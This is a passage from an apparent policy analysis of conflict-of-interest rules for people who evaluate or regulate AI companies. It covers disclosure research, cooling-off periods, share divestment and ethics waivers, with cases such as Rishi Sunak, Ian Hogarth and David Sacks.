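As an invented example, suppose a jar holds $20. An adviser with an undisclosed conflict of interest suggests $23, and the participant accepts it. After disclosure, the adviser suggests $29 and the participant subtracts $4, giving an estimate of $25. The participant now knows about the conflict, but the estimate is $5 too high instead of $3.

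Because the experimenters controlled who had a conflict and who disclosed it, they could show that disclosure caused the change, which the voting studies cannot do. That control required an artificial setting, in which the advisers dealt with strangers over small sums and had no professional reputation to protect. An evaluator who exaggerates in a published report on an AI model may have to defend the claim to specialists who can repeat the test. But if the report is confidential, its readers are in much the same position as the participants who relied on the advisers because they couldn't examine the jar themselves.

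The FDA's experience suggests another limit. In January 2002 it began requiring voters at meetings on particular drugs to disclose their interests in much more detail. Lurie and colleagues found that nearly all of them then stated the type and value of their interest and whether it involved the sponsor or a competitor, but the rates of declared ties and of recusal hardly changed. The new rules did not require voters to name the competitor, and the share of ties for which they did so fell from 54% to 1%.

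Publicity can still discourage people from accepting financial ties. In a commentary quoted by the Milbank Memorial Fund, David Rothman, a professor of social medicine, predicted that some doctors would become less willing to take drug companies' money once the companies had to report the payments. Publicity could similarly discourage advisers from accepting consulting fees, which they can refuse. It would do less about shares in a lab, because most former employees received them years before they considered a public job.

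Restrictions on taking part may have achieved more. From October 2007, another American law barred committee members from matters that could affect their financial interests unless the FDA granted a waiver. Congress relaxed the rules in 2012, as Pham-Kanter notes, but an older law still requires members with a conflicting financial interest to get a waiver. According to Gentilini and colleagues, several studies suggest that financial ties became less common among committee members after the 2007 law, with no similar fall among public speakers, whom the restriction did not cover. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exclusion, because the speakers don't have to disclose their ties either.

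The effect of a disclosure also depends on who receives it. If an AI institute publishes an evaluator's shareholding beside a test result, readers have to guess how far to discount the result. A manager who learns of the shareholding before the test can assign it to someone else.

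## Cooling-off periods: the rules and what happened when they changed

A cooling-off rule can bar a former official from taking a job with a company they oversaw, contacting their old office, working on a matter they handled in government, or using confidential information. A ban on the job costs the official a salary, while the other three restrictions let them start work at once but limit what they do there.

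Suppose an evaluator leaves a public AI institute for a lab whose models they tested. A ban on contact stops them from calling former colleagues about the lab's next test, but they can still tell the lab's staff what to expect. A ban on working on past matters keeps them out of any dispute over a model they tested, but they can still advise on the lab's next model. A confidentiality rule covers what they learned about rival labs, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they are obeying it. A ban on taking the job prevents all of this while it lasts, but it also prevents the evaluator from helping the lab find dangerous faults in its models.

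### What the main rules prohibit

American laws on the revolving door go back to at least the late 1800s. The current ones mainly restrict former officials from trying to influence the people they used to work with, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments*. The central statute, section 207 of Title 18 of the US Code, permanently bars former officials from lobbying the government for someone else on a case they personally worked on. For two years after they leave, it also bars them from lobbying for someone else on cases that were pending under their responsibility in their last year in government, even if they did no work on them. It does not stop them from joining a company they regulated.

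Senior staff face a further one-year bar on contacting their old agency to seek official action on any matter, including one that began after they left. Breaking these rules can lead to a year in prison, or five years if the breach was wilful. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) describes a large gap in the one-year bar. A former SEC lawyer can't attend a meeting with the agency's staff, but can prepare the colleagues who will, and can discuss SEC business with members of Congress.

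Bank examiners face an actual employment ban under section 1820(k) of Title 12. It covers anyone who was the senior examiner of a particular bank for at least two months of their last year in government. For one year after leaving, they may not accept pay from that bank, or from a company that controls it, as an employee, director or consultant. The penalties are a fine of up to $250,000 and exclusion from banking for up to five years. Examiners can still join other banks. If the same rule applied to AI evaluators, one who had led the testing of all five main developers would be barred from all of them for a year, which would amount to a one-year ban on frontier work.

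Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations, which covers officials at the EU AI Office, gives the institution more discretion. Officials must declare any job they intend to take in the two years after leaving. If the job relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the institution's interests, the institution can forbid it or set conditions. If it doesn't respond within 30 working days, the job is treated as approved. The institution should, in principle, also bar senior officials for 12 months from lobbying their former colleagues on matters they were responsible for.

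The UK's Business Appointment Rules also work case by case. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Advisory Board Member, UKAI Trade Organsiation Limited* (2026), the rules are meant to avoid reasonable concerns that an official was influenced by the prospect of a reward or will exploit inside information, or that the new employer will gain improper influence.

| Rules | Taking a job | Contacting the old office | Past matters | Confidential information |
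|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, section 207 | Allowed | One-year bar for senior staff | Permanent or two-year bar on lobbying | Other laws apply |
| US, section 1820(k) | One-year ban at the examined bank | Section 207 applies | Section 207 applies | Other laws apply |
| EU, Article 16 | Institution can forbid it for two years | Usually a 12-month lobbying bar for senior officials | Institution can set conditions | Lasting duty under Article 17 |
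| UK, Business Appointment Rules | Usually allowed on conditions | Usually a two-year lobbying bar | Limits set case by case | Bar with no end date |

### Rishi Sunak's job at Anthropic

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) to the former prime minister Rishi Sunak shows how the UK rules apply to a job with a frontier AI developer. Sunak wanted to become a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. He had launched the UK's AI institute and hosted the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and Anthropic had since signed a cooperation agreement with the government. He told the committee that he would advise the company's leaders on economic and geopolitical trends, have no contact with the UK government, and give his pay to charity.

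The committee allowed the job on five conditions. Sunak could not use privileged information, and this restriction had no end date. The other four applied for two years from his last day in office:

- He could not lobby the UK government for Anthropic or use his contacts to help it.
- He could not advise it on bids or contracts relating to the government's work.
- He could advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and only where this did not conflict with his time as prime minister.
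- He could not initiate any contact with the government on its behalf.

By then he had been out of office for 14 months, so the time-limited conditions had only about ten months left, and they expired in July 2026. The committee treated the delay itself as a safeguard, because much of what he knew had become outdated and the government had changed.

The committee found no sign that the job was a reward, because Sunak had made no decisions specific to Anthropic and had met the company only once, at a roundtable. This is a reasonable test for a favour to one firm, but it would miss a minister who had been generous to the whole AI industry and could then work for any company in it. The committee did acknowledge that some of his policies could be seen as benefiting Anthropic.

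Enforcement depended mostly on cooperation. The Ministerial Code required Sunak to follow the advice, and he had to report any change to his role. Anthropic promised in writing to keep his role separate from lobbying and have other staff deal with the government. But the letter set up no outside check on his work, and the advisory committee, which a parliamentary committee had called "toothless" in 2017, had no power to punish a breach.

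The government closed the committee on 13 October 2025, days after it published the letter. The prime minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards took over cases involving ministers, and the Civil Service Commission took over cases involving civil servants. The rules still produce similar conditions. In February 2026 the Commission considered the case of Michael Potter, a former Government Chief Digital Officer who wanted to advise UKAI, a trade body for AI companies. It set two-year limits on lobbying, bids and contact with government, and barred him from advising on policies he had helped to develop. The two years ran from his departure from government in November 2024, and he took up the post in March 2026, so these limits applied for only eight months of the new job.

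### Officials who keep their pay below the line

The extra one-year bar in section 207 applies to most senior staff only if their basic pay reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Kalmenovitz and colleagues used this threshold to measure how much officials wanted to avoid the restriction. They obtained about 22 million payroll records for federal civilian staff from 2004 to 2021, one per person per year.

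If nobody cared about the restriction, salaries should be spread fairly smoothly across the salary threshold. The researchers estimated that smooth distribution from salaries further away, allowing for the usual clusters at the top of each pay grade. They then looked for more people than expected just below the threshold and fewer than expected just above it. They found both in 33 of 166 agencies, including the SEC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises banks. On average, the person who gave up the most pay to stay below the threshold gave up about $6,400 a year.

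Kalmenovitz and colleagues calculate that almost half the staff who would otherwise have earned slightly more than the pay threshold responded in this way. They overstate this result by describing it as almost half the staff at these agencies. Among the staff they could follow over time there, only 4.3% were ever paid within $5,000 below the threshold.

Two checks support the idea that people were avoiding the restriction. When the researchers tested a threshold $20,000 lower, only two agencies showed a similar cluster. The better evidence comes from the SEC, whose staff were exempt from the one-year bar until April 2014. The cluster there appeared only after the exemption ended.

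The researchers then tested whether the restriction changed enforcement at the SEC. They compared 609 lawyers whose pay was within $5,000 of the threshold, over the four years before and after the change. Before the change, lawyers above and below the threshold brought similar numbers of cases. Afterwards, those above it brought more than those below it, and more of their cases involved fraud or went to court without a settlement. The restriction had made industry jobs less attractive to the lawyers above the threshold, so the result suggests that the hope of such jobs had been making them lenient.

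However, the lawyers could partly control which side of the line they were on. The share above it fell from 36% to about 6% after the change. Those who stayed above may have been the ones who cared least about an industry job and most about prosecuting fraud. If so, the gap between the groups could have widened without any lawyer changing how they worked. The finding is therefore much weaker evidence than the clustering, and it does not overturn deHaan and colleagues' earlier finding that lawyers who left for specialist defence firms had been relatively tough.

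Kalmenovitz and colleagues also built a model to predict the effects of other policies. A two-year bar would reduce leniency by only 0.5% and the supply of recruits by 0.13%, because many officials would avoid the bar by holding down their pay. Abolishing the bar would increase leniency by 1.7%. Doubling the cost of being lenient, for example by making leniency easier to detect, would reduce leniency by 50.2% but would also reduce the supply of recruits by 4.1%.

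It would be a mistake to conclude from this that monitoring works a hundred times better than a longer ban. In simplified form, the official in the model chooses leniency *l* to maximise

*bl* − ½γ*l*²,

where *b* is what an extra unit of leniency adds to future pay and γ sets its cost. The best choice is *l* = *b*/γ, so doubling γ halves leniency whatever the data show. The model also assumes that leniency improves job prospects. It therefore can't test the schooling hypothesis, under which a ban could weaken enforcement.

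The estimates also changed considerably as the work developed. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), a summary of a talk given six months before this version of the paper, reported clustering at 13 agencies and a 2% fall in leniency from doubling the restrictions. It is well established that officials avoid the threshold, but the size of the effect on regulation remains uncertain.

### Electricity regulators and congressional staff

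American states adopted revolving-door laws at different times, so researchers can compare states that had just passed one with states that had not. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long 2012) makes this comparison for electricity prices between 1960 and 1996. State commissioners set the prices, and one who hoped to work for a power company might set them too high. The laws covered state employees in general and rarely mentioned these commissioners, so states probably did not pass them because of high electricity prices.

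Electricity prices for industrial users rose more slowly for about three years after a law took effect and then returned to their earlier trend. Prices for households and commercial customers showed no effect. Law and Long suggest that the effect faded because regulators eventually had to let the power companies recover their costs. They also suggest that industrial users benefited and households did not because industrial users were well organised and gained influence when the power companies lost some. A ban on jobs at AI labs could similarly help whichever other group lobbies an AI regulator most effectively, with no guarantee that the public would benefit.

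*Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) found that commissioners in states with these laws had less expertise, served shorter terms and were less likely to work in the private sector afterwards. The laws therefore did restrict commissioners' careers. These results come from comparing commissioners in different states, which may have differed in other ways. Still, losing expertise would harm a new AI regulator more than any other loss.

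In 2007, the Honest Leadership and Open Government Act barred senior congressional staff, defined as those earning at least 75% of a member's salary, from lobbying their former employers in Congress for a year. The Senate adopted tougher limits on contact than the House. Drutman and Cain, in *Congressional Staff and the Revolving Door*, found that moves into lobbying within a year of leaving fell more among covered staff than among others, and most among Senate committee staff. Lobbying firms responded by hiring more of the senior Senate committee staff who were not covered, and more covered staff from House committees, where the rules were weaker.

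An abstract of an earlier draft, posted on Election Law Blog, reported a much smaller effect on whether staff ever became lobbyists. The law seems mainly to have delayed the moves. That may be enough to make inside information outdated, but it does little to stop someone from going easy on a future employer. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street*, which used records of all congressional staff from 2001 to 2016, found that some kept their pay below the 75% line after the law passed. Two studies of different parts of the US government have therefore found that some staff avoid restrictions by staying below a pay threshold. A rule for AI officials should depend on what they worked on and what they know, because an evaluator on modest pay can hold more valuable secrets than a well-paid manager.

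### What the rules cost

Some evidence suggests that these rules deter people from public office. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2025) studied state legislatures that adopted revolving-door laws at different times. Under these laws, fewer new candidates ran for office, sitting members were less likely to leave, and more elections were uncontested. The fall in new candidates was particularly large among independents and moderates. One explanation is that people with strong political convictions are more willing to accept a financial sacrifice. A strict ban at an AI institute could similarly leave it with applicants who already have strong views for or against the labs.

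Cooling-off laws apparently made legislators stay longer, while utility commissioners served shorter terms. Legislators who want to delay a cooling-off period can run for re-election, but commissioners often depend on a governor to reappoint them. The commissioner results may also reflect other differences between states. Either way, a regulator can't assume a cooling-off law will help it keep its staff.

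Officials can also get around a ban by choosing a different kind of job. Someone barred from lobbying can become an adviser and tell lobbyists whom to call. American law generally does not require people to register as lobbyists if lobbying takes up less than a fifth of their time for a client, so Drutman and Cain's figures would miss many advisers. A rule that covers only employment may also miss consulting, board seats and work for a trade body. An official on secondment, or temporary loan, to a think tank that a lab funds has not left government, so a cooling-off period that starts on their last day of service has not begun.

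A full employment ban also leaves expertise unused. A former evaluator who can't work for any lab for a year could teach or do academic research, but would fall behind on the newest models. The institute that trained them would lose their skills too. Garden leave reduces the evaluator's financial loss but doesn't put those skills to use.

### What a year of garden leave would cost

If an evaluator earns $172,400, the 2021 pay level that triggers the American restriction, a year of garden leave costs the institute that salary plus pension contributions and other benefits. The institute also has to pay a replacement. The leave adds 25% to the salary cost of employing the evaluator if they worked there for four years, and 50% if they worked there for two.

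If an institute with 50 evaluators lost 12 each year and six of them joined labs, garden leave for those six would cost about $1.03 million a year. That is about a tenth of what Congress gave the US centre for fiscal 2026, a serious expense for an underfunded body.

If the lab offers $500,000 a year, the evaluator would still lose $327,600 by waiting on a public salary, before counting any shares. Garden leave makes it possible to pay the rent during a ban, but it may not persuade someone with a lab's offer to take the public job instead. An evaluator who already planned to take a year off might also accept a lab job just to get paid for that year, so the institute should require them to repay the money if they never start the job.

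Garden leave works only if the departing employee stops receiving new confidential information. Having them help with current tests would make better use of their salary, but it would also keep their confidential knowledge up to date. They could instead train new staff in published methods or write up results from models no longer in use.

### How long the period should last

An official's knowledge loses value much faster than their contacts do. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, estimates that AI capabilities advance in cycles of weeks to quarters, compared with several years for credit cycles in banking. A friendship with a former colleague can last a whole career.

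Suppose technical secrets lose half their value every four months and contacts lose half theirs every four years. The table shows how much of its value each would keep.

| Time since leaving | Value of technical secrets | Value of contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 35% | 92% |
| 12 months | 13% | 84% |
| 24 months | 2% | 71% |

With these numbers, the first six months of a job ban remove 65 percentage points of the secrets' value and the next six remove about 23, although both periods cost the same in garden leave. Most of the contacts' value would remain even after two years. A short job ban combined with a longer contact ban is therefore much better than a single period for both. The contact ban also costs little, because the person can work while it applies.

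A six-month cooling-off period would be a sensible starting point for an evaluator who has seen several labs' confidential results, with a two-year restriction on contacting their former agency. The evidence for these exact figures is thin. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) examined the careers of 420,153 people in top corporate positions and found that firms became more likely to win government contracts after appointing a former regulator who had left their agency within the previous two years. Emery and Faccio attribute this to the regulator's knowledge. If so, knowledge about government purchasing stays useful for longer than the four months I assumed for AI secrets in my illustration. Knowledge about how an AI institute makes decisions may too.

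Some technical secrets keep their value until a specific event. A hidden set of test questions stays valuable for as long as the institute uses it, and a rival lab's plans stay secret until the lab announces them. In those cases, the cooling-off period could end when that event happens instead of on a fixed date. For example, an evaluator could join a lab once the institute had replaced the tests, with a maximum wait so that a slow institute could not delay the move indefinitely.

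A cooling-off period of this length does little to stop evaluators from being lenient in the hope of a reward. In the payoff model described earlier, an evaluator who tests all three possible employers chooses a toughness of 2.6, compared with a normal level of 5. If the evaluator expects to spend ten years in industry, a one-year ban reduces the value of the job by roughly a tenth and raises toughness only to 2.84. The effect would be larger if a lab's shares soared during the missed year. But a regulator worried about leniency would do better to have a second team check the evaluator's work than to extend the ban from one year to two.

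Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* describes research on SEC staff who came from industry, and reports the researchers' view that professional loyalties may outlast restrictions of one or two years. The study covers people entering government, where the usual restriction is a period of recusal, so it offers little evidence on how long an official should wait before leaving for a lab.

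### Proposals for AI officials

Mehta proposes cooling-off periods before officials can join labs, disclosure of private meetings, and enough technical expertise in government to check the labs' claims. He does not say how long the periods should be or which officials they should cover. His plan also relies on technical staff from the labs, who would rotate through working groups that respond to reports of dangerous capabilities. If these staff counted as officials, a cooling-off period would stop them from returning to their employers, and few would volunteer. Otherwise, they could return immediately with what they had learned about rival labs. Mehta would have them recuse themselves from some matters, and would keep each group independent of the labs whose reports it receives. Neither measure would stop them from taking back what they remember of a competitor's report.

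The rules could also differ according to the new job. A 2025 proposal on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, written with financial regulators in mind, would base restrictions on the agency a person leaves and their role in the private sector. An AI institute could let a former evaluator join a lab's safety-testing team after six months but require a longer wait to join its government relations team. Labs could easily move people between teams after hiring them, so the institute would need a written undertaking from the lab, like the one Anthropic gave for Sunak, as well as a power to inspect and a penalty for breaches.

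## Shares in AI companies: divestment, thresholds and waivers

A cooling-off period does not affect shares that officials already owned when they arrived. Share ownership is one of the ties that Pham-Kanter linked to favourable votes. The obvious remedy is to sell the shares, but how quickly an official can do that depends on how lab staff hold their wealth.

### How lab staff hold their wealth

Labs pay staff partly in options, which give a right to buy shares later at a fixed price, and partly in restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises of shares that vest, or become the employee's, once certain conditions are met. Most RSUs at Anthropic require four years' service, and they also depended on the company going public, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Before the listing, an engineer with four years' service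 had therefore met only one of the two conditions.

People who leave a company early normally lose any equity that has not vested. According to Anthropic's accounts, if the company had listed its shares at the end of June 2026, it would have recorded a cost of $2.9 billion for the restricted stock units staff had earned by then, and another $23.7 billion over the following years. About nine-tenths of the cost was for work that staff had not yet done. These accounting values are a poor guide to what the shares would sell for, but staff who leave Anthropic for a public institute would probably give up a large part of their pay.

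Vested shares in a private company are also hard to sell. The company can usually restrict who buys them, and American securities law lets holders sell such "restricted securities" to the public only after registration or under specific exemptions, according to *shares eligible for future sale*, model prospectus text from the law firm Cooley. Some private companies therefore organise occasional sales, in which investors buy shares from staff at a set price. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that some Anthropic employees sold part of their holdings privately to investors before the listing. A recruit cannot count on such a sale in the first several months of a public job, or at all.

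### What the stock-market listings changed

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October 2026 and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. It raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly hold a combined $232 billion in equity (Compton, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, 2026). That averages about $44 million each, although the earliest employees probably hold far more than the rest.

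The listing gave these employees a market price and plenty of buyers, but they can't sell all their shares at once. Like most companies that go public, Anthropic has a lock-up, an agreement that stops insiders from selling for a fixed period. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most employees must use a trading plan that sets the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. American rules require at least 30 days between making the plan and the first sale, and Anthropic makes many employees wait 60.

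Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that the staged releases also cover former employees and consultants, so leaving the company does not end the lock-up. The largest release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever is earlier. The seven co-founders must keep most of their shares for up to a year. American federal agencies normally give an employee no more than 90 days to sell a conflicting holding, so an agency could order a recruit from Anthropic to sell shares that they are contractually barred from selling.

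The delay matters because the share price has moved a lot. Anthropic's shares closed 17.1% above the $83 offer price on their first day and were falling again before the market opened the next morning, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that they later dropped below the offer price and then recovered to 45% above it. An official who held $1 million of shares at the offer price and sold the permitted 10% at once would have gained $405,000 on the remaining $900,000 at the later price, more than two years' pay for most public evaluators. A trading plan would stop the official from using inside knowledge to choose a sale date, but a lenient decision before that date could still raise the price they get.

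OpenAI remains private. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*), but by December, after a funding round that valued the company at $1.25 trillion, investors expected the listing in 2027 at the earliest. An AI institute that hires from both companies will have some recruits whose shares have a market price but are subject to a lock-up, and others whose shares have no market price and no buyer.

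### Shares pledged to charity

Some lab employees have promised to give away much of their equity. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that pledges by Anthropic's founders and employees, together with the 5% of shares the company has promised to a public benefit fund, cover roughly 20% of the company. Shares may seem harmless if the official who holds them will never spend the money.

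Whether shares pledged to charity still create a conflict of interest depends on what the official has given up. An official who has only announced a plan to donate still owns the shares, can change their mind, and has the same legal interest as any other shareholder. One who has irrevocably transferred the shares to a charity no longer gains personally, but may still care very much how much the charity gets. If an official has put $8 million of a $10 million holding into a fund for malaria treatment, a 10% rise in the share price is worth $200,000 to the official and $800,000 to the fund. Someone willing to give away that much might be influenced more by the fund's gain than by their own.

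American law attributes to officials the financial interests of any organisation they serve as a director, trustee or employee, so an official who sits on the board of a foundation that holds lab shares has a conflict. The law generally doesn't cover an official who has donated to a fund but has no such post there and only suggests how it should spend its money.

Pledging shares can also give an employee voting rights in the company. Anthropic has a class of employee shares that have no economic value but carry votes on certain matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the filing, reports that employees receive them almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. An official who kept these votes would be helping to govern a company they oversee, even with no money at stake. The safest rule for pledged shares is to complete the gift before the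 job starts, have the charity sell the shares promptly, and give up any votes that came with the pledge.

### When holding shares is a crime

The main American law is section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code, which makes it a crime for employees of the federal executive branch to work on certain matters in which they have a financial interest. The penalties are the same as for breaking the lobbying restrictions in section 207. An employee with lab shares has to answer four questions:

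1. Is this a "particular matter"? A test of one company's model is, and so is a rule aimed at the few companies that train frontier models. A general debate about AI and the economy is not.
2. Would the employee take part "personally and substantially", for example by deciding, recommending or investigating?
3. Does the employee have a financial interest in it? The interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner and an outside employer count as the employee's own. So do those of a company with which the employee is negotiating a job.
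4. Would the matter have a direct and predictable effect on that interest?

If all four answers are yes, the employee must stay out of the matter, get rid of the interest, qualify for an exemption or obtain a waiver. An evaluator who holds lab shares and does none of these commits an offence even if the report is fair and the shares did not influence it.

The answer to the fourth question is somewhat uncertain for AI testing. Because the US centre's findings are not binding, a lawyer could argue that a test has no direct effect on the developer's value. That argument is weaker when the government uses the results to decide on export controls, and basing an ethics policy on it would be unwise.

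### Why small-holding exemptions rarely help

The Office of Government Ethics (OGE), the federal agency that oversees these rules, has exempted holdings it considers too small to matter. Under part 2640 of Title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations, an employee may work on a matter that involves a specific company while owning up to $15,000 of its shares. For rules that affect a whole industry, the limits are $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 in all of them together. Shares owned by the employee's spouse and minor children count toward these limits.

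These exemptions cover only publicly traded securities, so an official with even $500 of shares in a private lab gets no exemption. One reason is that anyone can use a market price to check whether a public holding is under the limit, whereas the value of private shares may depend on a year-old funding round.

Anthropic's listing brought its shares within the exemption, but this helps hardly any former employees because the $15,000 limit equalled only about 180 shares at the offer price. The exemption is useful for a career civil servant who bought a few shares through a broker.

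The rules are more lenient for funds because funds dilute an official's interest in any one company. Diversified mutual funds are exempt whatever the amount, so an official can keep an index fund that holds Anthropic along with hundreds of other companies. A fund that specialises in one industry is exempt only up to $50,000. Venture capital funds, which are the most likely to hold shares in private AI companies, usually qualify for neither exemption.

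An official can also hold an indirect stake in an AI company by owning shares in one of its investors. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14% (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). If Anthropic made up a tenth of Amazon's value, a 10% rise in Anthropic would add about 1% to Amazon, or $1,000 for an official with $100,000 of Amazon shares. That incentive is weak but grows with the size of the holding, and the official might not disclose the shares on an ethics form that covers only "AI companies".

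A spouse's unvested equity is a harder problem because the couple can't sell it. Suppose an official sells all their shares in a lab, but their spouse still works there and has $1 million in unvested shares. Section 208 treats those shares as the official's own, so the official has to stay out of the lab's matters for as long as the spouse works there, unless a waiver allows otherwise. The criminal ban doesn't cover shares held by an unmarried partner, although the couple's finances may be just as closely connected.

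The government itself may also become a shareholder. VandeHei and Allen report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated the idea of giving the US government a 5% stake in the company, which would be worth $62.5 billion at its latest valuation. The plan is preliminary and would probably need approval from Congress. If it went ahead, the government would have a reason to be lenient with OpenAI that officials could not remove by selling their own shares.

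### Deferring the tax on a forced sale

Selling shares that have risen a lot in value can produce a large tax bill, but section 1043 of Title 26 lets federal officials postpone it. Before selling, the official must obtain a certificate of divestiture, which OGE issues if the sale is reasonably necessary to comply with conflict-of-interest rules. The official then has 60 days from the sale to put the proceeds into US government bonds or an approved diversified fund. The tax on the gain is due only when the official sells those investments.

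Suppose an official sells $2 million of shares that cost almost nothing, and the tax rate is 25%. Without a certificate of divestiture, the official pays $500,000 in tax and has $1.5 million left to invest. With one, the official can reinvest the whole $2 million. The tax is still owed eventually, so the benefit is the return on $500,000 in the meantime.

A recruit who sells shares to avoid appearing conflicted on the first day loses the deferral if the sale comes before the certificate. The certificate defers only capital gains tax, so it does not defer the income tax due when RSUs vest, and it does not help someone whose lock-up prevents a sale.

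Section 1043 doesn't offer the deferral to special government employees, the temporary or part-time officials whom agencies often appoint for their outside expertise. A professor who advises a testing centre two days a week, or an investor who advises the president, must therefore pay the full tax at once when they sell their shares. This makes selling more expensive for the people whose outside work is most likely to create conflicts, and a waiver more attractive to them. Members of Congress and their staff can't use the deferral either, nor can officials of British or international bodies.

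### Ian Hogarth's frozen price

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the UK's Foundation Model Taskforce in June 2023 and remained chair as it became the AI Safety Institute and then the AI Security Institute. He held shares in several companies in its field. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) sets out the agreement he made with the department's most senior civil servant.

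The department judged four of his investments to be directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold the first three, along with his shares in Faculty, an AI company the department had judged out of scope. He arranged to receive no personal gain from his investment in Stability AI.

Unusually, the department and Hogarth priced the shares at their value on the date he became chair, rather than on the date of the sale, so he made nothing from any rise in value while he was in office. The register lists no amounts, but he probably gave up a great deal of money, because Anthropic grew enormously between 2023 and its listing at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

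The main difficulty with private shares is that a sale can take months. A frozen price solves this because, from the first day, the official has nothing to gain from a higher valuation, even before anyone signs a sale contract. But a buyer who pays the June 2023 price for shares that have since risen gets a bargain, and that buyer could be the official's friend or business partner. The register does not name the buyers, so the public has to trust the department to rule this out.

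Hogarth also remained a general partner at Plural, an investment firm, and kept several directorships. He agreed to take no part in Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. He also agreed not to pass on confidential information and to stay out of government purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest. The agreement made an exception where he was only a minority passive investor in a collective fund. He could therefore have kept some exposure to AI companies, though with less money at stake and less control over the investments.

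The register also covers his family. His wife runs a carbon-removal start-up and has invested in companies that the department judged to be outside the institute's work. Publishing even this much lets outsiders challenge the judgement, but they cannot check it without the companies' names.

### David Sacks's waivers

David Sacks, a technology investor, became the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025. He was a special government employee and remained a general partner at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded. According to *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025), he and the firm sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, of which at least $85 million was his own. They kept stakes in private crypto companies, including stakes worth about 2.5% and 1.1% of his assets.

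The White House allowed Sacks to work on crypto policy anyway. Section 208 lets the official who made an appointment waive the ban after deciding that an interest is "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of the employee's services. According to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), the White House accepted in its March 2025 waiver that Sacks could affect the value of his own investments, but pointed out that his remaining interests in private crypto companies made up less than 3.8% of his total investment assets. The waiver covered matters that affected the crypto industry generally, according to the memo quoted in The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*.

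Sacks received a second waiver, for his AI holdings, in June, according to *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025). He had sold stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI. But he and Craft Ventures still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025).

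Kathleen Clark, a professor of government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance. She objected that they lacked a rigorous, objective analysis and let Sacks profit from his post. Warren argued that the public couldn't check the 3.8% figure because his financial disclosure form was confidential. She also asked what role OGE had played, since the president had dismissed its director shortly before the first waiver.

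Sacks responded on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. That is hard to dismiss, because a special government employee can't defer the tax on a sale. He also said that OGE had found no conflicts among his firm's investments and had approved his waivers, but the White House wrote in the crypto waiver that it had consulted OGE and made the decision itself.

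Sacks's temporary status also led to a dispute over how many days he had worked. A special government employee is supposed to work no more than 130 days in any 365-day period and, unlike regular staff, may take pay from a private employer for time spent on government work. In a letter released by Senator Warren's office (2025), eight members of Congress calculated that Sacks would have passed the limit on 25 July 2025 if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. Craft Ventures said he was dividing his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay below the limit, and the White House counted only the days on which he did government work. No count was published, so outsiders could not check whether he had exceeded the limit.

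Judging a holding by its share of someone's wealth favours the rich, though there is a serious argument for it. Losing $50,000 would hurt a junior evaluator far more than a billionaire, and could well influence the evaluator's decisions more. But for someone with $2 billion, 3.8% of their wealth is $76 million, while a former lab engineer with $3 million, nearly all in one company, would fail the same test over a much smaller sum. A government that relied on the test would find it easier to hire investors than the people who had built the models.

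Even a portfolio of hundreds of companies gives its owner a financial reason to be lenient towards the whole industry, as do the stakes in several labs discussed earlier. In December 2025 Sacks helped shape an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, a measure that OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had sought. That doesn't show that his holdings influenced him, since many people without such investments also preferred a single national framework. Under an arrangement like Hogarth's, though, there would have been little reason to ask whether any holding it covered had influenced him.

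### An engineer with $5 million in a private lab

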